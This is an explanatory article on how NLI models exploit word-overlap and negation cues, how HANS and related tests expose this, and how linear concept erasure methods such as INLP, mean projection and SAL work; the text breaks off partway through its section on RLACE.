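# Removing spurious lexical cues from natural language inference models with linear concept erasure

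## Natural language inference, its lexical cues and the idea of erasing them

Natural language inference (NLI) is the task of assigning one of three labels to a pair of sentences, a premise and a hypothesis, according to whether the hypothesis must, might or cannot be true given the premise. Suppose the premise is "The president advised the doctor on Monday." The hypothesis "The doctor received advice" must then be true, so the label is entailment. "The president told the doctor to retire" may or may not be true, so the label is neutral. "The doctor has never received advice" cannot be true, so the label is contradiction.

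Models that learn this task from examples also learn shortcuts. In the standard training data, a hypothesis that only repeats words from its premise usually follows from it, and a hypothesis with a word such as "never" usually contradicts it. A model can score well by relying on these patterns, but it then fails on sentences that break them. Linear concept erasure is a proposed fix that leaves the trained network unchanged. It applies a simple geometric operation to the numbers the network computes for each sentence pair, so that a classifier given those numbers can no longer use the shortcut. The difficulty is doing this without making the model worse at inference.

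### How the training data came to contain cues

Most of the relevant studies train models on MultiNLI, which Williams, Nangia and Bowman (2017) describe in *A Broad-Coverage Challenge Corpus for Sentence Understanding through Inference*. They drew premises from ten kinds of written and spoken English, including government reports, fiction and telephone calls, and hired 387 crowd workers to write the hypotheses. For each premise, a worker wrote one sentence that was definitely correct, one that might be correct and one that was definitely incorrect. This produced about 433,000 pairs, of which 392,702 form the training set. Four more workers labelled each pair in the development and test sets. The majority label matched the writer's intended label for 92.6% of these pairs, so the labels are mostly sound.

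Gururangan, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2018), in *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data*, suggested that the cues arose because workers settled on habits that let them write sentences quickly. A worker can quickly write a false sentence by negating the premise. *Mitigating Spurious Correlations in NLI via LLM-Synthesized Counterfactuals and Dynamic Balanced Sampling* (2025) gives the example of a worker who turns "A boy in a large pool" into "Nobody is in a pool". To write a true sentence, a worker can delete words from the premise or replace a specific word with a general one, such as "dog" with "animal". Gururangan and colleagues inferred these habits from word counts and sentence lengths, and offered them as a possible explanation. They also stressed that such habits do not make any single example wrong. "Nobody is in a pool" does contradict the premise about the boy,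 but too many contradictions in the data use negation like this.

### Word overlap and negation

Here, a cue is a surface property of the input that predicts the label without determining it. Word overlap, for example, is a cue for entailment. "The president advised the doctor on Monday" entails "The president advised the doctor", and every word of the hypothesis occurs in the premise. "The doctor advised the president" also uses only words from the premise, but the premise does not entail it. In *Right for the Wrong Reasons*, McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen (2019) define the lexical overlap heuristic as the assumption that a premise entails any hypothesis built from its own words. In their challenge set, HANS, this assumption is wrong half of the time.

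Negation is a cue for contradiction. It gives the right answer for the boy in the pool but the wrong one for the premise "The last swimmer has left the pool" and the hypothesis "Nobody is swimming in the pool", where the premise entails the hypothesis. Experimenters define the cue narrowly. Sagawa, Koh and colleagues (2019), in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, counted a pair as containing negation if "nobody", "no", "never" or "nothing" appeared in the hypothesis. The list omits "not", so "The president did not advise the doctor" counts as a sentence without negation. An experimenter who erases negation defined this way is erasing only the presence of those four words.

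The two cues also depend on different parts of the input. A program can detect a negation word from the hypothesis alone, but a network has to compare the premise and hypothesis before it can represent their overlap.

### Representations, directions and projections

A neural network such as BERT, the language model on which many of these studies build, converts the sentence pair into numbers and transforms them through a series of layers. The resulting list of numbers, 768 in the smaller standard version of BERT, is called the representation, or embedding, of the pair. A final component, the classifier, turns the representation into a label.

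Suppose a representation has only two numbers. Each sentence pair is then a dot on a sheet of paper, and the numbers give its horizontal and vertical position relative to the average of all pairs. Suppose also that dots lie further to the right the more the two sentences conflict in meaning, and that they lie high if the hypothesis contains a negation word and low otherwise. The premise "A boy in a large pool" with the hypothesis "Nobody is in a pool" might lie at (1, 3). The hypothesis "The boy is asleep in bed" conflicts just as much with the same premise but has no negation word, so that pair might lie at (1, −3).

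A linear classifier divides the sheet with a straight line and gives the dots on each side a different label. It multiplies each of a dot's two numbers by a fixed weight, adds the results and checks whether the sum exceeds a threshold. The weights define a direction, drawn as an arrow at right angles to the line, and only a dot's position along that arrow affects its label. The arrow of a contradiction classifier points straight to the right if the classifier does not use negation, and tilts upwards if negation words count as evidence for contradiction. With 768 numbers, the line becomes a flat surface in a space we cannot draw, but the arithmetic is the same.

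A linear classifier can also be used as a probe. Researchers freeze the network, train the classifier to predict some property from its representations, and take good accuracy as a sign that the representations encode that property.

A projection removes a direction. It slides every dot along the chosen arrow until all dots lie on one line at right angles to it. If v is an arrow of length one and z is the representation, the new representation is

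z′ = z − (v · z) v,

where v · z, the position of z along the arrow, is the sum of the products of their matching numbers. Taking v = (0, 1), straight up, moves both of the example dots to (1, 0). The height that separated them is gone and the conflict in meaning is intact. No linear classifier can now tell which of the two had the negation word.

Holstege, Wouters and colleagues (2023), in *Removing Spurious Concepts from Neural Network Representations via Joint Subspace Estimation*, assumed that the cue and the task each occupy their own set of directions. They noted that this may not hold in real representations, since training may have mixed the two or dropped one of them.

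### The erasure procedure

If a model's output depends on a property of the input, the numbers from which the model computes that output must carry information about the property. *LEACE* (2023) therefore proposes erasing this information from those numbers as a way to limit the model's use of the property without retraining the model or inspecting its weights. Applying this procedure to a cue in NLI takes four steps.

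1. Label examples for the cue. For negation, a program searches each hypothesis for the listed words. For overlap, it compares the words of the two sentences. These labels are separate from the labels for entailment, neutral and contradiction.
2. Fit the eraser. With the network frozen, use the cue labels to find the direction or directions that predict the cue. One can train a probe and take its weights as the direction. A single projection often leaves other directions from which a new probe can still recover the property, as *Null It Out* (2020) points out, so some methods train and project repeatedly. Others calculate the map at once from the statistics of the data.
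3. Transform the representations. The eraser is a fixed matrix, sometimes with a constant added, and it applies to every representation, including those of new sentence pairs for which nobody has labelled the cue.
4. Keep or refit the classifier. The old classifier can go on working with the altered representations, or one can train a new linear classifier on them.

Whether the classifier is refitted in the last step affects what an experiment measures. Without refitting, its weights still fit the old positions of the dots, so it may fail even if the altered representations contain the information it needs. A refitted classifier can adapt to the new positions, and its accuracy shows what a linear rule can still extract from them. Holstege, Ravfogel and Wouters (2025), in *Preserving Task-Relevant Information Under Linear Concept Removal*, noted that refitting is typically not feasible for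 language models because of the computation and data required. For an NLI model with three output labels, refitting takes little computation.

According to the same paper, linear erasure is complete when no linear classifier can predict the concept better than one that always gives the same answer. This is called linear guardedness. It is equivalent to zero covariance between the altered representation and the concept, meaning that none of the representation's numbers tends to rise or fall with the cue. A more flexible classifier might still find the cue in a curved pattern in the representations, but this matters less when erasure happens at the last layer, where only a linear classifier follows.

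### What counts as success

Erasure must suppress the cue, so that the model's answers no longer depend on it, while preserving the model's ability to make the inference judgement. Both requirements are needed because an eraser could remove the cue completely by setting every representation to zero, or preserve the task by changing nothing. Many studies reduce the inference judgement to a choice between contradiction and everything else. Kumar, Tan and Sharma (2022), in *Probing Classifiers are Unreliable for Concept Removal and Detection*, gave preservation more weight. They would accept some of the concept remaining in practice, but not the loss of task information correlated with it.

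Average accuracy is a poor guide to either test. The invented figures below describe two classifiers on 1,000 sentence pairs, in which a negation word usually accompanies a contradiction.

| Group | Pairs | Classifier that relies on negation | Classifier that does not |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contradiction, negation word | 450 | 98% | 90% |
| Contradiction, no negation word | 50 | 40% | 88% |
| Not contradiction, negation word | 50 | 30% | 86% |
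| Not contradiction, no negation word | 450 | 98% | 90% |
| Average over all pairs | 1,000 | 91.7% | 89.7% |
| Worst group | | 30% | 86% |

The classifier that relies on negation has the higher average accuracy. Even a rule that ignored the premise and answered "contradiction" exactly when it found a negation word would score 90%. The 100 pairs in the middle rows reveal the reliance, but they are too few to change the average much. The large groups in the table, where cue and label agree as they usually do in training, are called majority groups, and those where they disagree are called minority groups. Worst-group accuracy is the lowest accuracy among all combinations of label and cue. A successful eraser should raise it for a model that relied on the cue, without lowering the average much.

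The same gap appears in real data, though it is smaller. Sagawa and colleagues trained BERT on MultiNLI with empirical risk minimisation (ERM), the standard method, which minimises average error. Three labels and two values of the cue gave them six groups. The model was right on 82.5% of test pairs overall and on 65.7% in its worst group. Entailments with a negation word were the rarest group, with 1,521 of the 206,175 pairs in their training split. But the rarest group need not be the hardest. *Selective Classification Can Magnify Disparities Across Groups* (2020) reports that standard models tend to do worst on neutral pairs with negation words.

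"Minority" examples are those that break the link between cue and label, and they are not always few. *Modeling the Q-Diversity in a Min-max Play Game for Robust Optimization* (2023) lists MultiNLI counts in which 57,498 contradictions have no negation word and only 11,158 have one. The link is much stronger in the invented table than in MultiNLI.

A model may also have low accuracy on a group because the group's sentences are difficult. Kumar and colleagues therefore compared a model's accuracy on minority groups with that of a clean classifier, trained only on examples that share one value of the cue. This classifier cannot learn the link between cue and label, so its errors give an idea of how hard the sentences are in themselves.

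### Why the cue is hard to isolate

In the two-number picture, the eraser could remove the vertical direction and leave the horizontal one alone because the direction was given in advance. In practice, we have to find the direction from data in which the cue and the label are correlated, so a classifier trained to detect the cue can also use task information. Holstege and colleagues illustrated this in their 2023 paper with photographs of cows on grass and penguins on snow, where a classifier trained to recognise grass may learn to look for the cows' horns.

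Suppose that NLI pairs with negation words lie higher on the sheet and also further to the right on average, because more of them are contradictions. Erasing only the vertical direction is then not enough, because the horizontal position still predicts better than chance whether a pair contains a negation word. Complete linear erasure has to remove a slanted direction, such as v = (0.6, 0.8).

The projection along that arrow moves the boy's two pairs in opposite directions. The pair with "Nobody is in a pool" goes from (1, 3) to (−0.8, 0.6), and the pair with "The boy is asleep in bed" goes from (1, −3) to (2.08, −1.56). A fixed classifier that labels everything right of zero a contradiction got both pairs right before the erasure, but now gets the pair with the negation word wrong. The classifier did not depend on the cue before, and the attempt to remove the cue has made it do so. Kumar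 and colleagues illustrated this failure with a similar picture, in which the task was to predict a person's profession and the concept to remove was gender.

Refitting the classifier does not fully restore what was lost. After the projection, all dots lie on a single line, and each dot's position is a fixed blend of conflict in meaning and negation that no linear classifier can separate. In a representation of 768 numbers, other directions may still encode the information needed for inference. The damage therefore depends on how widely the network has spread that information across them and on how closely cue and label are correlated in the data used to fit the eraser.

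## What counts and challenge sets show about the two cues

### Guessing the label without the premise

A model given only the hypothesis cannot determine whether it follows from the premise. If the model still predicts the label better than chance, the hypotheses must contain cues to the label. Gururangan and colleagues ran this test with fastText, an off-the-shelf classifier that treats a sentence as an unordered collection of words and adjacent word pairs. They concluded that a system can do well on the standard datasets "without modeling natural language inference".

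In *Hypothesis Only Baselines in Natural Language Inference*, Poliak, Naradowsky and colleagues (2018) repeated the test on ten NLI datasets. On six, a model given only the hypothesis did significantly better than always choosing the most common label. They suspected that irregularities in word choice and grammaticality were responsible, and recommended comparing every new NLI model with a version given only the hypotheses.

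*Contrastive Explanations for Model Interpretability* (Jacovi, Swayamdipta and colleagues, 2021) reports that a hypothesis-only baseline labelled 52.3% of the MultiNLI development pairs correctly. Guessing would be right about a third of the time, because the crowd workers wrote one hypothesis for each of the three labels.

Replacing the crowd workers with language models does not remove the problem. *Hypothesis-only Biases in Large Language Model-Elicited Natural Language Inference* (2024) reports that hypothesis-only classifiers reached high accuracy on three datasets with machine-written hypotheses and on a filtered version of SNLI, an older crowdsourced dataset. Classifiers trained on one language model's sentences also did much better on another language model's sentences than on SNLI, so the language models may share patterns of their own.

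These tests can detect negation but not overlap, which depends on both sentences.

### How the cues are spread over the labels

Jacovi and colleagues also counted both cues in the MultiNLI development set. They counted a pair as overlapping only if every content word of the hypothesis occurred in the premise, in any order.

| Pairs with the cue | Share of all pairs | Entailment | Contradiction | Neutral |
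|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full content-word overlap | 5.7% | 63.7% | 29.6% | 6.7% |
| Negation in the hypothesis | 14.8% | 21.4% | 61.0% | 17.6% |

With no correlation, each label would make up about a third of the pairs in each row. Negation nearly doubles the share of contradictions, mostly by reducing the share of neutral pairs. Overlap nearly doubles the share of entailments but leaves the share of contradictions close to a third. Full overlap is therefore mainly evidence that a pair is not neutral. Many experimenters reduce the task to contradiction or not, and full overlap then predicts very little about the label.

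Negation accounts for only part of what a hypothesis-only model can exploit. If the three labels are equally common, the shares in the table imply that a rule answering "contradiction" whenever the hypothesis contains negation and "entailment" otherwise would be right on about 39% of pairs, compared with 52.3% for the hypothesis-only model. An eraser that removed negation perfectly would still leave the other cues in the hypothesis.

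The numbers depend heavily on the definition of the cue. McCoy and colleagues counted pairs in the MultiNLI training set in which every word of the hypothesis, including words like "the" and "of", occurs in the premise. They found 2,158 entailments and 261 pairs with another label. Defined this way, the cue is much purer, since 89% of the pairs are entailments, but it covers only 0.6% of the training set. Of the 261 exceptions, 133 have negation in the premise but not in the hypothesis, such as "I don't care" followed by "I care". A model could learn to treat these as a special case, which would leave even fewer pairs that contradict the general rule.

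How often negation appears in contradictions depends on which words are counted. *UNMASK* (Ravuru and Srivastava, 2026) used a list of 21 negation words, including "not" and contractions such as "don't", and found at least one of them in 31.6% of the contradictions it examined. By the counts given earlier, the four words used by Sagawa and colleagues appear in only about 16% of the contradictions in MultiNLI.

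Ravuru and Srivastava measured the strength of each correlation with an odds ratio. The odds of contradiction are the number of contradictions divided by the number of other pairs. The odds ratio is the odds for pairs with the cue divided by the odds for pairs without it, so a value of 1 means no correlation. The ratio for the 21 negation words was 2.86. About 53% of the pairs with a negation word were contradictions, compared with roughly 28% of the pairs without one. The paper's introduction gives 2.86 as the ratio for "never" alone, but its tables give it for the full list.

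Counts like these describe the data, and a model's accuracy on similar data adds little. Jacovi and colleagues also recorded the answers of RoBERTa-large, a larger successor of BERT, on the development set. It labelled 60.7% of the pairs with negation as contradictions, almost exactly the true 61.0%. A model that understood the sentences would produce that figure, but so could a model that relied on negation if its errors cancelled out. Distinguishing between these models requires testing them on minority examples.

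### The design of HANS

HANS supplies minority examples for the overlap cue. McCoy and colleagues built it around three heuristics, each a special case of the one before. The most general is the lexical overlap heuristic described earlier. The subsequence heuristic applies only if the hypothesis appears in the premise as an unbroken run of words. The constituent heuristic applies only if that run is also a complete grammatical unit, such as a clause.

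Each heuristic has ten templates, five in which the heuristic gives the right answer and five in which it gives the wrong one. A program filled every template with words 1,000 times, which produced 10,000 pairs for each heuristic and 30,000 in all. The pairs for a general heuristic exclude those that fall under a narrower one. For example, a pair that tests lexical overlap never has a hypothesis that is an unbroken run of words from the premise.

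McCoy and colleagues also chose nouns and verbs that fit together in any arrangement, to keep a model from rejecting a hypothesis merely because it was implausible, as it might with "The book read the student". They used only verbs that occur in the MultiNLI training set at least 50 times in each grammatical construction the test required. HANS has two labels, entailment and non-entailment, because the line between neutral and contradiction was often unclear for these sentences. To score a model trained on three labels, they counted both neutral and contradiction as non-entailment.

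They then trained the smaller standard version of BERT on MultiNLI, and it scored 84% on the test set. The table gives its accuracy on HANS, where guessing would score 50%.

| Heuristic | A pair on which it fails | BERT on entailments | BERT on non-entailments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lexical overlap | "The doctors visited the lawyer." / "The lawyer visited the doctors." | 95% | 16% |
| Subsequence | "The senator near the lawyer danced." / "The lawyer danced." | 99% | 4% |
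| Constituent | "If the actor slept, the judge saw the artist." / "The actor slept." | 98% | 16% |

BERT answered "entailment" almost every time. Three older architectures did the same, getting at most 11% of any group of non-entailments right. BERT did reject about half of the hypotheses taken from an "if" clause or a similar one, and 39% of those that rearranged the members of a conjunction, but it rejected none of those that swapped subject and object.

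Difficulty alone does not explain this pattern. Crowd workers also found HANS harder than MultiNLI and labeled 76% of pairs correctly, but they did about equally well on entailments (75%) and non-entailments (77%). Three linguists averaged 97% accuracy.

### Whether BERT lacked the information or did not use it

An eraser can only remove information. If BERT's last-layer representation no longer records who visited whom, deleting the overlap cue will not let a classifier reject "The lawyer visited the doctors". How much erasure could achieve therefore depends partly on why BERT fails on HANS.

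McCoy and colleagues blamed the training data more than the network. BERT does well on other tests that require telling subjects from objects, and they doubted that training on MultiNLI had substantially changed what it could represent. To test whether better data would help, they added 30,000 new pairs built on the HANS templates to the MultiNLI training set. BERT then scored 100% on every part of HANS, and its accuracy on MultiNLI did not fall.

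The improvement carried over only partly to unfamiliar sentences. When McCoy and colleagues left some templates out of the added data, BERT still did well on hypotheses that dropped an opening adverb such as "probably" or "certainly", but it scored 0% on passive sentences of the withheld types. The experiment shows that BERT can learn the distinctions when training requires them, but it does not show that a BERT trained on MultiNLI alone keeps them in the representation that reaches the classifier, where erasure usually takes place.

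HANS scores also vary between studies of nominally the same model. The figures in the table average about 55% over all of HANS. For ordinarily trained BERT, Ravuru and Srivastava's results imply about 52%, while *Looking at the Overlooked* (Rajaee, Yaghoobzadeh and Pilehvar, 2022) reported 64%. Its three training runs averaged 29.3% on the non-entailments, with a standard deviation of 4.6 points. A remedy's gain of a few points on HANS therefore means little without a baseline from the same study and several training runs.

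### What happens when few words overlap

Every hypothesis in HANS takes all its words from the premise, so the set tests only full overlap. Rajaee and colleagues also tested lower levels of overlap, which they defined as the fraction of hypothesis words that occur in the premise. They trained BERT and RoBERTa on MultiNLI and tested them on all of SNLI, divided into seven bands of overlap. Their results for four of the bands follow.

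| Share of hypothesis words found in the premise | BERT, entailment | BERT, non-entailment | RoBERTa, entailment | RoBERTa, non-entailment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 99.7% | 13.3% | 99.7% | 17.6% |
| 80% to under 100% | 92.9% | 83.0% | 95.9% | 92.7% |
| 40% to under 60% | 74.2% | 91.9% | 85.8% | 90.2% |
| Above 0 and under 20% | 55.5% | 96.7% | 68.6% | 96.0% |

The strong preference for entailment appears only when the overlap is complete. With one or two new words in the hypothesis, both models recover most of their accuracy on non-entailments. When the two sentences have no words in common, BERT misses nearly half of the entailments. For example, "A couple sits in the grass" entails "People are outside". Rajaee and colleagues called this preference for non-entailment the reverse bias, and found that three remedies that improved results on HANS did little to reduce it.

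The training data would encourage such a bias. In Ravuru and Srivastava's sample of MultiNLI, 88.5% of entailments had more than two words in common with the premise. Their figures imply that only about 16% of the pairs with less overlap were entailments, about half the share expected if overlap and label were unrelated. Low overlap is therefore also a cue, and it covers far more of the data than complete overlap does.

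Low accuracy on entailments with little overlap is weaker evidence of a shortcut than the HANS results, because these pairs may simply be harder. Recognising that "People are outside" follows from the sentence about the couple requires knowing that couples consist of people and that grass usually grows outdoors. Non-entailments with little overlap may also be easier, since many of the hypotheses describe an unrelated event. Rajaee and colleagues did not use a clean classifier like Kumar and colleagues' to separate difficulty from bias.

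Their results complicate the choice of label for erasure. An eraser fitted to the label "all hypothesis words occur in the premise" targets complete overlap, while one fitted to the fraction of shared words targets the degree of overlap.

### Whether models use the correlations they could learn

HANS tests for overlap but not negation, and it requires experimenters to know the shortcut in advance. Ravuru and Srivastava automated both the search for cues and the check that a trained model depends on them. They gave GPT-4o, a language model from OpenAI, unlabelled pairs from a sample of 5,000 MultiNLI examples and prompted it for surface patterns that might predict the label, each written as a short program that returns true or false for any pair. It produced 625 patterns, of which 172 remained after Ravuru and Srivastava repaired faulty programs and removed duplicates. They tested these for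 correlation with a label, repeated the test on held-out pairs and kept the ten with the highest combined scores.

They then edited the sentences to find out whether BERT and RoBERTa used each pattern:

1. GPT-4o rewrote a pair that contained the pattern, changing as little as possible, so that the pattern disappeared and the correct label stayed the same. For instance, one could replace "Nobody is in a pool" with "The pool is empty".
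2. A program checked that the pattern had gone, and a second language model, Qwen3-32B, checked that the label still held. If either check failed, GPT-4o tried again.
3. The trained NLI model labelled both versions. If it relied on the pattern, its probability for the associated label should fall after the edit.

A pattern counted as used by a model if the probability fell by more than three percentage points on average and the fall was statistically significant. By this standard, BERT used nine of the ten patterns and RoBERTa used six. For each model, every pattern was classified the same way in all three training runs.

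| Pattern | Label | Odds ratio | Share of that label's pairs | Fall in probability (points) | Used by |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| More than two shared words | Entailment | 3.49 | 88.5% | 15.0 | Both |
| Shared words exceed half the length of the shorter sentence | Entailment | 3.18 | 38.7% | 13.2 | Both |
| Shared words exceed 40% of all distinct words in the pair | Entailment | 3.08 | 26.2% | 11.4 | Both |
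| One of 21 negation words in the hypothesis | Contradiction | 2.86 | 31.6% | 7.9 | Both |
| "Never", "none", "nothing" or "nowhere" in only one sentence | Contradiction | 5.58 | 6.4% | 8.6 | Both |
| Hypothesis more than 1.5 times as long as the premise | Neutral | 3.26 | 9.1% | 11.1 | Both |
| "There", "was", "is" or "are" in the premise, "no" or "none" in the hypothesis | Contradiction | 5.39 | 4.2% | 6.8 | BERT |
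| "And", "but" or "however" in the premise, "never" or "always" in the hypothesis | Contradiction | 3.35 | 2.0% | 6.7 | BERT |
| An absolute such as "all" or "never" in both sentences, negative in only one | Contradiction | 8.05 | 1.6% | 10.1 | BERT |
| "Always", "all" or "every" in the premise, "never", "none" or "no" in the hypothesis | Contradiction | 10.01 | 1.0% | 7.4 | Neither |

The falls in the table seem to be BERT's, since RoBERTa's were below three points for the three patterns that only BERT used.

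Neither model used the pattern with the highest odds ratio. Ravuru and Srivastava took this as evidence that models do not always exploit a strong correlation in the data. The principle is sound, but this example supports it only weakly. Judging by the reported shares, the odds ratio of 10 came from about six held-out pairs. The test of the models used only 27 edited pairs and, by the paper's estimate, had about a one-in-three chance of detecting an effect of the size observed. The measured fall of 7.4 points is almost as large as the 7.9 points for ordinary negation, which they tested on 421 edited pairs.

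The difference between BERT and RoBERTa is better evidence. For the pattern of "there" or "is" in the premise and "no" in the hypothesis, the same 78 edits clearly lowered BERT's probability but barely changed RoBERTa's. The results for the other two patterns RoBERTa ignored are less clear. But all three are rare combinations of words, and RoBERTa still depended on negation in general and on all three measures of overlap, so the experiment is no evidence that either main cue had become harmless in the newer model.

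The method may overstate the dependence for two reasons. If a pair contained several of the patterns, GPT-4o removed them together, so the fall in probability may reflect more than one cue. Some edits also weakened the meaning. When a person checked 50 of the accepted NLI edits, 45 clearly kept their label, but others made changes such as "never" to "rarely". A model that understands the sentences should be less confident of a contradiction after such a change.

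### Larger models

The two models in these experiments are old and small. In *Task-Level Natural Language Priors as Learning Signals for Low-Resource LLM Training* (September 2026), Gao, Zhang and colleagues tested two larger ones, LLaMA 3.1 (8 billion parameters) and Qwen 2.5 (7 billion). They fine-tuned each on 1,000 MultiNLI pairs and tested it on all 30,000 HANS pairs.

With ordinary fine-tuning, LLaMA correctly classified 99.9% of the entailments in HANS and 39.2% of the non-entailments. Qwen scored 99.2% and 45.1%. Both scored above 91% on held-out MultiNLI pairs, with neutral and contradiction merged into one label. Their preference for entailment was weaker than that of the 2019 BERT, but both still did worse than chance on the pairs that the heuristics get wrong. RoBERTa's average in the experiments of Rajaee and colleagues was slightly higher, at 48.2%, after training on the full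 MultiNLI set. The results aren't directly comparable because the training data differed, but the larger models still had the problem despite their size.

Gao and colleagues also put a warning before every training example not to infer entailment merely because the words of the hypothesis occur in the premise. When they tested the models without the warning, accuracy on non-entailments had risen to 42.3% for LLaMA but fallen to 43.4% for Qwen. Their own training method, which uses such statements differently, raised accuracy to 47.5% for LLaMA and 50.3% for Qwen.

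All of these scores come from fine-tuned models, so they don't measure how often a current model fails on HANS when simply asked whether one sentence follows from another. Fine-tuning may itself create the shortcut. Rajaee and colleagues turned NLI into a fill-in-the-blank question for a BERT that had not been trained on the task, and found no bias toward either label. A few training examples were enough to produce a bias toward entailment, and balancing those examples for overlap partly prevented it. But BERT was weak on such questions, so its lack of bias without training is weak evidence of how a much more capable model would behave.

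### In what sense the cues are spurious

Researchers disagree about what makes a cue spurious, and the answer affects what an eraser should remove.

Gardner, Merrill and colleagues (2021), in *Competency Problems*, took the broadest view. In a task that requires an understanding of language, they argued, no single feature should carry information about the label by itself, because its contribution depends on the rest of the text. Any correlation between one feature and the label then counts as spurious. Ravuru and Srivastava adopted a similar definition. An attribute a is spuriously correlated with a label y if

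P(Y = y | A = a) ≠ P(Y = y),

that is, if knowing the attribute changes the probability of the label. Negation qualifies, because it raises the probability of contradiction from about 33% to 53%. The definition identifies a fault in the dataset. It does not follow that a model should ignore the feature.

*Are All Spurious Features in Natural Language Alike?* (Joshi, Pan and He, 2022) distinguishes features that are irrelevant to the label from features that a reader needs but that are not enough on their own to determine the label. A "!!" that an experimenter adds to the end of a hypothesis is irrelevant because deleting it never changes the correct label, however strongly the two correlate in the training data.

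Negation is different because a model sometimes needs the negation word to label a pair correctly. Given the premise "A boy in a large pool", the hypothesis "Nobody is in a pool" is a contradiction, and changing "Nobody" to "Somebody" turns it into an entailment. The negation word alone does not determine the label, though, as the earlier example of the last swimmer showed.

Word overlap fits the second category more loosely. Some entailments, like the one about the couple in the grass, have no overlap. But to infer that "The president advised the doctor on Monday" entails "The president advised the doctor", a model has to detect that the two sentences mention the same people and the same action. Changing "doctor" to "lawyer" in the hypothesis lowers the overlap and removes the entailment.

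Ravuru and Srivastava distinguished overlap and negation from words that express sentiment. They applied their method to film reviews, where words such as "excellent" and "terrible" correlate strongly with the rating. They tested 13 patterns of this kind, and editing the words out while preserving the sentiment did not significantly change BERT's predictions for any of them. They expected this because such words express what the task measures, whereas they considered overlap and negation "logically independent of the inference relation". That is true in the sense that neither cue determines the label across all pairs. In the pair about the pool, however, "Nobody" is the reason for the contradiction, much as "terrible" can be the reason a review is negative.

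NLI requires a model to detect negation and compare the words of two sentences. Balancing the dataset would remove the correlation and leave both abilities intact, but concept erasure removes information about the feature itself. Erasure is most dangerous early in the network, before later layers have combined "nobody" with the rest of the sentence. By the last layer, the network has already combined them, and the classifier may no longer need information about whether a negation word was present, provided that the representation still encodes the resulting contradiction. Erasing an irrelevant marker like "!!" poses no such problem at any layer, so success with one is only limited evidence that the same method can safely erase negation.

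## How linear erasers work

The erasers below all start from a representation z of each training pair and a cue label c, which is 1 if the pair has the cue and 0 otherwise. In their basic form, they don't need entailment, neutral or contradiction labels, unlike later erasers such as JSE, SPLINCE and TC-LEACE.

A small example, adapted from *LEACE*, shows how they differ. Suppose the first of two numbers is 1 if the sentences conflict in meaning and −1 if they do not. The second number equals the first plus 1 if the hypothesis has a negation word, and the first minus 1 if it has none. Four kinds of pairs, all equally common, then lie at these positions:

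| Pair | Position | After one round of INLP |
|---|---|---|
| Conflict, negation word | (1, 2) | (1.5, 1.5) |
| Conflict, no negation word | (1, 0) | (0.5, 0.5) |
| No conflict, negation word | (−1, 0) | (−0.5, −0.5) |
| No conflict, no negation word | (−1, −2) | (−1.5, −1.5) |

Cue and task are uncorrelated here, so an eraser should be able to remove the negation word and keep the conflict.

### INLP: removing one probe after another

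Iterative nullspace projection (INLP), the method of *Null It Out*, removes the direction that a probe uses and repeats this until probes stop working.

1. Train a linear probe to predict c from z, and call its weights w.
2. Replace every representation with z′ = z − [(w · z) / (w · w)] w. This is the projection described earlier, for an arrow of any length. Since w · z′ = 0 for every pair, the probe now gives all of them the same answer. The vectors for which w · z = 0 form the null space of w, hence the name.
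3. Train a new probe on the projected representations, project again, and continue.
4. Stop when a new probe does no better than always guessing the more common value of c, or after a fixed number of rounds.

The eraser is the product of all the projection matrices. Each new probe's weights are at right angles to those of the earlier probes if training starts from zero weights and minimises a convex loss by gradient descent. For a binary cue, n rounds therefore remove n directions. Multiplying many matrices accumulates rounding errors, so *Null It Out* computes the final projection from all the stored directions at once.

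In the example, a probe can detect the negation word perfectly by subtracting the first number from the second, which gives w = (−1, 1). Removing this direction puts all four kinds of pairs on the diagonal (last column of the table). But the pairs with a negation word still lie further up the diagonal on average, so a new probe can classify three of the four kinds correctly. INLP therefore needs a second round to remove the diagonal as well, which moves all pairs to (0, 0) and also erases the information about conflict.

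Real representations have more directions, but INLP removes many of them. *Null It Out* ran 35 rounds to remove gender from word vectors and trained 300 probes to remove it from BERT's representations of short biographies.

*Better Hit the Nail on the Head than Beat around the Bush* (Haghighatkhah, Fokkens and colleagues, 2022) explained why a single round removes so little. The probes in *Null It Out* were mostly support vector machines, which separate two groups with the boundary that leaves the widest gap between them. Only the points nearest the gap determine that boundary, and so the direction that is removed. Most points have no influence on it, so the two groups can remain far apart on average after the projection.

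### Mean projection and SAL

Haghighatkhah and colleagues proposed using all the points. Their method, mean projection, takes the average representation m₁ of the pairs with the cue and the average m₀ of the pairs without it, and removes the direction between them:

d = m₁ − m₀,  z′ = z − [(d · z) / (d · d)] d.

Both groups then have the same average. In the example, the averages before the projection are (0, 1) and (0, −1), so d points straight up. The projection moves all conflicting pairs to (1, 0) and all others to (−1, 0), whether or not they contain the negation word, so a classifier can still detect the conflict but not the negation word.

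Haghighatkhah and colleagues used mean projection on word vectors labelled as masculine, feminine or neutral, which reduced a linear classifier's accuracy to 34.1%, about the same as guessing. INLP reduced it to 34.9%, but typically needed 10 to 15 projections to remove gender. Mean projection removes n − 1 directions for n groups, so it needed only one for two groups.

Spectral attribute removal (SAL), which Shao, Ziser and Cohen (2022), in *Gold Doesn't Always Glitter*, introduced, approaches the problem through covariance.

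1. Subtract the averages from the representations and the cue labels.
2. Compute the covariance of each of the representation's numbers with each cue label. With 768 numbers and one label, this gives a list of 768 covariances. With several labels, it gives a matrix.
3. Apply a singular value decomposition to the matrix. This yields directions at right angles to each other, ordered by how strongly the representations covary with the labels along them.
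4. Remove the first k directions. Shao and colleagues chose the smallest k for which the largest singular value exceeds the next one by more than a set factor.

For a binary cue, SAL and mean projection are the same method. If a share p of the pairs has the cue, the average of all representations is p m₁ + (1 − p) m₀, and therefore

Cov(z, c) = p m₁ − p [p m₁ + (1 − p) m₀] = p (1 − p)(m₁ − m₀).

The covariance is a multiple of the difference between the means, so there is only one direction to remove, and both methods remove it.

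Shao and colleagues had to remove two directions from their word vectors. Removing the first had no effect on a gender classifier, and removing the second reduced its accuracy to 50.2%. One would expect this if the data was not centred, because the leading direction can then be the average of all the vectors. Anyone implementing SAL should check that the data is centred.

SAL is also fast because it needs no repeated training. Computing the projection for BERT's representations of the biographies took 0.35 seconds with SAL and 35 minutes with INLP.

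### RLACE: a game between a projection and a probe

Ravfogel, Twiton and colleagues (2022), in *Linear Adversarial Concept Erasure*, looked for the projection that makes a concept hardest to predict. Their answer explains INLP's weakness more generally: the direction that best predicts a concept is usually not the one whose removal makes the concept hardest to predict.

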